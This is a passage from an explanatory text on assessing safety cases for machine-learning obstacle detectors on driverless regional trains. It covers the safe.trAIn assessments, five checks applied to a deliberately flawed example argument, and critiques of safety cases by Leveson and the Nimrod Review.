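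Rail standards put a tool in class T3 if its output can end up in the finished product. This class includes compilers and the programs that train neural networks. An engineer can, at least in principle, check a compiler's output against the source code. But if a training program skips every picture with more than ten labelled people without reporting it, the network will be slightly worse, and an engineer can't tell why from its parameters.

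The assessors also had doubts about the source of the safety target. Zeller had based the 1% limit partly on ATO-RISK, but according to Röhrig, that project's results did not fully transfer to safe.trAIn. The German risk matrix used in ATO-RISK has little standing in European standards, and its allowance for barriers relies partly on periodic tests, which find barriers that have broken since the last inspection but are little help against a weakness the network has had since training. TÜV Rheinland preferred an event tree, which starts with an event such as an obstacle on the track and branches at each point where a safeguard may work or fail.

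The partners added a section to the technical safety report, called "Section 2½", for uncertainties they could not resolve. In EN 50129, section 2 of that report explains why the system works correctly, and section 3 covers what happens when parts fail. A network that misses crouching people fits neither section. The new section covers such cases, in particular dangerous errors that testers found but developers could not remove without risking side effects. Recording them there is honest, and it is probably the most useful idea in the assessment. But developers could also list problems there without dealing with them, so every entry needs a consequence, such as a lower speed or a driver on board at dusk.

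Röhrig concludes that the method only needs fuller and more precise application. That seems too generous. More staff and recordings would help with the number of tests, but there is still no proven remedy for the gap between synthetic and real data, one of the four concerns the project left open. In the summary sheet for the same *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, Röhrig and Walter (2025) state more bluntly that the detector's performance rules out the intended use.

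The assessment was also a rehearsal because TÜV Rheinland, a partner in the project, led the work on the requirements for the safety case and contributed to the architecture and safety concept. An assessment body under Regulation 402/2013 would not be allowed to do this work. Missing test data delayed the safety case until near the end of the project, so the assessors also started late.

### Five checks on an argument

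An assessor cannot repeat all the work behind a safety case, but can find many of the important defects by asking five questions. The questions are in this order because there is no point examining the data behind a metric that is unrelated to any hazard.

| Check | Defect it exposes |
|---|---|
| Does each metric lead to a hazard? | A good score that would stay good if the train became dangerous |
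| Do the thresholds have grounds beyond expert judgement? | A pass mark that the team chose because the detector could reach it |
| Are the test data independent of the training data? | A test of memory |
| Does something enforce the ODD's limits in operation? | A limit that exists only on paper |
| Has the team shown that simulated results carry over to reality? | A simulator that is easier than the railway |

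The following argument for the regional train is invented and deliberately flawed, though every line in it looks respectable:

- Claim: The train misses at most 1% of persons on the track at speeds of up to 120 km/h.
- Evidence: The detector achieves a mean average precision of 0.94 on 20,000 test pictures. A panel of experts considers 0.90 sufficient.
- Evidence: The team recorded 100,000 pictures on 40 journeys, drew the test pictures from them at random and trained the detector on the rest.
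- Context: The ODD excludes fog with a visibility of less than 300 metres.
- Evidence: In a simulator, the detector missed none of 2,000 persons in heavy rain.

To check that the metric reflects the hazard, the assessor asks the team to explain, step by step, how a fall in mean average precision would lead to a collision. The team won't be able to, because the metric ignores distance, and a train travelling at 120 km/h has to detect a person about 761 metres ahead. If only 3% of the people in the test pictures are more than 600 metres away, the detector can miss all of them and still find 97% of the people. The team should replace the metric with the share of encounters in which the system reports the person in time. In a literature review, Tagiew found no widely accepted metric that connected the railways' safety requirements with the work of AI developers, which explains why such mismatches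 are common.

**Grounds for the threshold.** The panel's threshold of 0.90 may be right, but nobody can check it. The assessor should ask when the experts chose it, what they then knew about the detector's results, and what would go wrong at 0.85. A threshold is better if the assessor can recalculate it, for example from a tolerable hazard rate and a measured frequency of obstacles, or from measured driver performance of the kind Tagiew and Balaji call for.

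Some expert judgement will remain. Zeller and Schnitzer consider it necessary because it may be impossible to determine how an individual AI safety concern affects the whole system. The standards do not remove this need. Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that the standards never state how effective their measures against software faults have to be. Nobody can therefore show that a set of measures for machine learning is equally effective. The assessor can still demand that the experts wrote down their reasons before they saw the results.

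**Independent test data.** The team put a random fifth of the pictures in the test set, so a test picture has only a 4% chance of having both its neighbours there. The other 96% of test pictures have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, taken perhaps a tenth of a second earlier or later. The test is therefore very weak evidence of how well the detector finds people who aren't in the training data.

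Setting aside whole journeys would solve this problem, but it would also show how little the team had tested, which was hard to see from the count of 20,000 pictures. If the 40 journeys contain 60 encounters with people, eight journeys would provide about 12 encounters. Even with no misses in those 12, the team could claim only that the miss rate is below about 22%.

**Limits in operation.** The argument excludes dense fog, but fog can form halfway through a journey. The assessor should ask which device measures visibility, how often it is wrong and what the train does when visibility drops just below the limit, to 299 metres. A written rule is not enough on a train without a driver. The best evidence is a test in which engineers run the train as visibility falls below the limit and watch what it does.

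This check also shows that the limit itself is wrong. At a visibility of 300 metres, the ODD still allows the train to travel at 120 km/h, but the train can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 73 km/h or less. The ODD needs a speed limit that decreases as visibility decreases.

**Simulation and reality.** If the 2,000 simulated encounters are independent, they support a miss rate below about 0.15% in the simulator. To connect this with real rain, the team has to stage some encounters on a real track, reproduce them in the simulator and compare the results. Moving the person further away until the detector begins to fail gives a more informative comparison than pass rates, which could both be 100% even if the simulator is unrealistic. If the detector begins to fail at 700 metres in the simulator and 450 metres on the track, the simulated evidence is of no use for a train that needs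 761 metres.

The argument also lists no failures, a defect that Section 2½ would have revealed. A detector with a mean average precision of 0.94 gets some of its test pictures wrong, and the assessor needs to see which ones. If most of the missed people are children, or are standing on a level crossing, that matters more than the score.

An assessor can accept a safety case with conditions. The evidence might support running the train more slowly, only by day, or with a driver on board for a period, and EN 50129 allows a safety case to end with such conditions. In this example, even a restricted service would need new tests.

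### How sure can an assessor be?

"The detector misses at most 1% of people" is a claim about the train, and how strongly someone should believe it is a separate question. A statistical statement such as "with 95% confidence" accounts for the risk of a lucky sample, but not for the risk that the staged encounters were unlike real ones.

Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning* (2023), sort uncertainty by where it arises. For the regional train, their account could look like this:

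- **The world:** The line is too varied for anyone to describe completely, and it changes. Somebody may cross it on a horse.
- **The observation:** The sensors and the recordings capture only part of what is there. At 700 metres, a person may cover only a few pixels.
- **The decision:** The model may draw the wrong conclusion from a perfectly good picture, because of what it learned in training.

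The distinction helps an assessor because the remedies differ. More training does not help if the camera cannot resolve the person, nor does a better camera if nobody thought of horses. Burton and Herd also examine where an argument can be weak. The team may be wrong about the context, for instance if the ODD does not match the line, or about the evidence, as with the random split of the pictures. The conclusion may also fail to follow even when each piece is sound. Burton and Herd recommend combining numerical evidence with reasoning in words, and continuing to revise the argument once the system is in use.

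*Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University, describes a method for finding weak points in a safety case. The team writes down every reason for doubt, called a defeater, and becomes more confident in the case as it eliminates them. For example, a sub-claim might be that the detector finds people in fog, with 300 staged encounters as evidence. A defeater can challenge the claim itself ("in last November's fog, the detector missed a track worker"), the evidence ("the visibility meter was broken that day"), or the inference from the evidence to the claim ("all 300 people were standing, so the result does not cover people lying down").

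The team can report the fraction of doubts it has eliminated, for example nine out of ten. This fraction is easy to misread because splitting one easy doubt into five raises it, and the remaining doubt may be about a hazard that could kill someone. The list of doubts is far more useful than the count. An assessor should write their own list before reading the team's, then add any doubts the team missed.

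Other researchers want to express confidence as a number. Experts might give each sub-claim a score between 0 and 1, and a formula then combines these into a score for the top claim. The result depends heavily on the formula. Ten sub-claims with a score of 0.95 each give 0.95 if the formula averages them, but about 0.60 if it multiplies them. If the team then discovers that the fog test used the wrong recordings, the score for that sub-claim falls to 0. The product also falls to 0, but the average is still about 0.86, even though the argument no longer has valid evidence about fog.

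Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposals of this kind in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that proponents usually supported a technique with one worked example that gave a plausible result, and seldom with an experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway then constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible results. They concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

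This criticism applies to confidence scores for whole arguments. It does not affect the statistical limits on a miss rate, which follow from counted encounters and stated assumptions. A team may still find confidence scores useful for deciding which sub-claim to work on next, but a score of 0.93 is no stronger a reason to let a train run without a driver than the guesses used to calculate it.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

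Nancy Leveson of MIT, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommends that engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe instead. She also notes that most publications on safety cases explain how to write one or express opinions, and offer no data on whether safety cases work.

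The standard example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed the year before, should have identified the danger of fuel near a hot air duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise and assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser had not properly checked the work.

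A driverless train raises a similar concern. Nobody can yet assume that such a train is safe because it has always run safely, but after five years without an incident, people will. At 20 dangerous obstacles a year, the fleet of 50 trains would have met only about 100 by then, too few to support even the 1% target.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind their authors what to look for. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system. These changes answer the objection about paperwork reasonably well, though a case with 22 safety concerns and dozens of micro-ODDs will be hard to keep short.

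Leveson's objection is harder to answer. Searching for defeaters responds to it directly, and so does STPA, whose results a team can use as the hazards in its safety case. But neither makes a team want to find problems just before a deadline. The strongest defence of safety cases is that the alternatives suffer from the same bias and make it harder to see. A team that follows a standard also wants to pass. Adler and Klaes point out that an auditor can then check every document the standard requires, but the reasons why those documents show that the system is safe stay implicit. A safety case at least writes those reasons down, so a sceptic can challenge them. Rail also has no standard for learned components that a team could follow instead.

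Both TÜV organisations report that assessing a system with machine learning involves less checking against rules and more individual expert judgement, so a company could look for a lenient assessor. The two assessments in safe.trAIn both conclude that the method seems suitable in principle, that the evidence for its effectiveness is incomplete, and that the detector is not good enough. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but both assessors were partners in the same project, and a detector that falls short of its required range is an easy case to agree on. A better test would be to give the same borderline safety case to several assessors who have never worked together.
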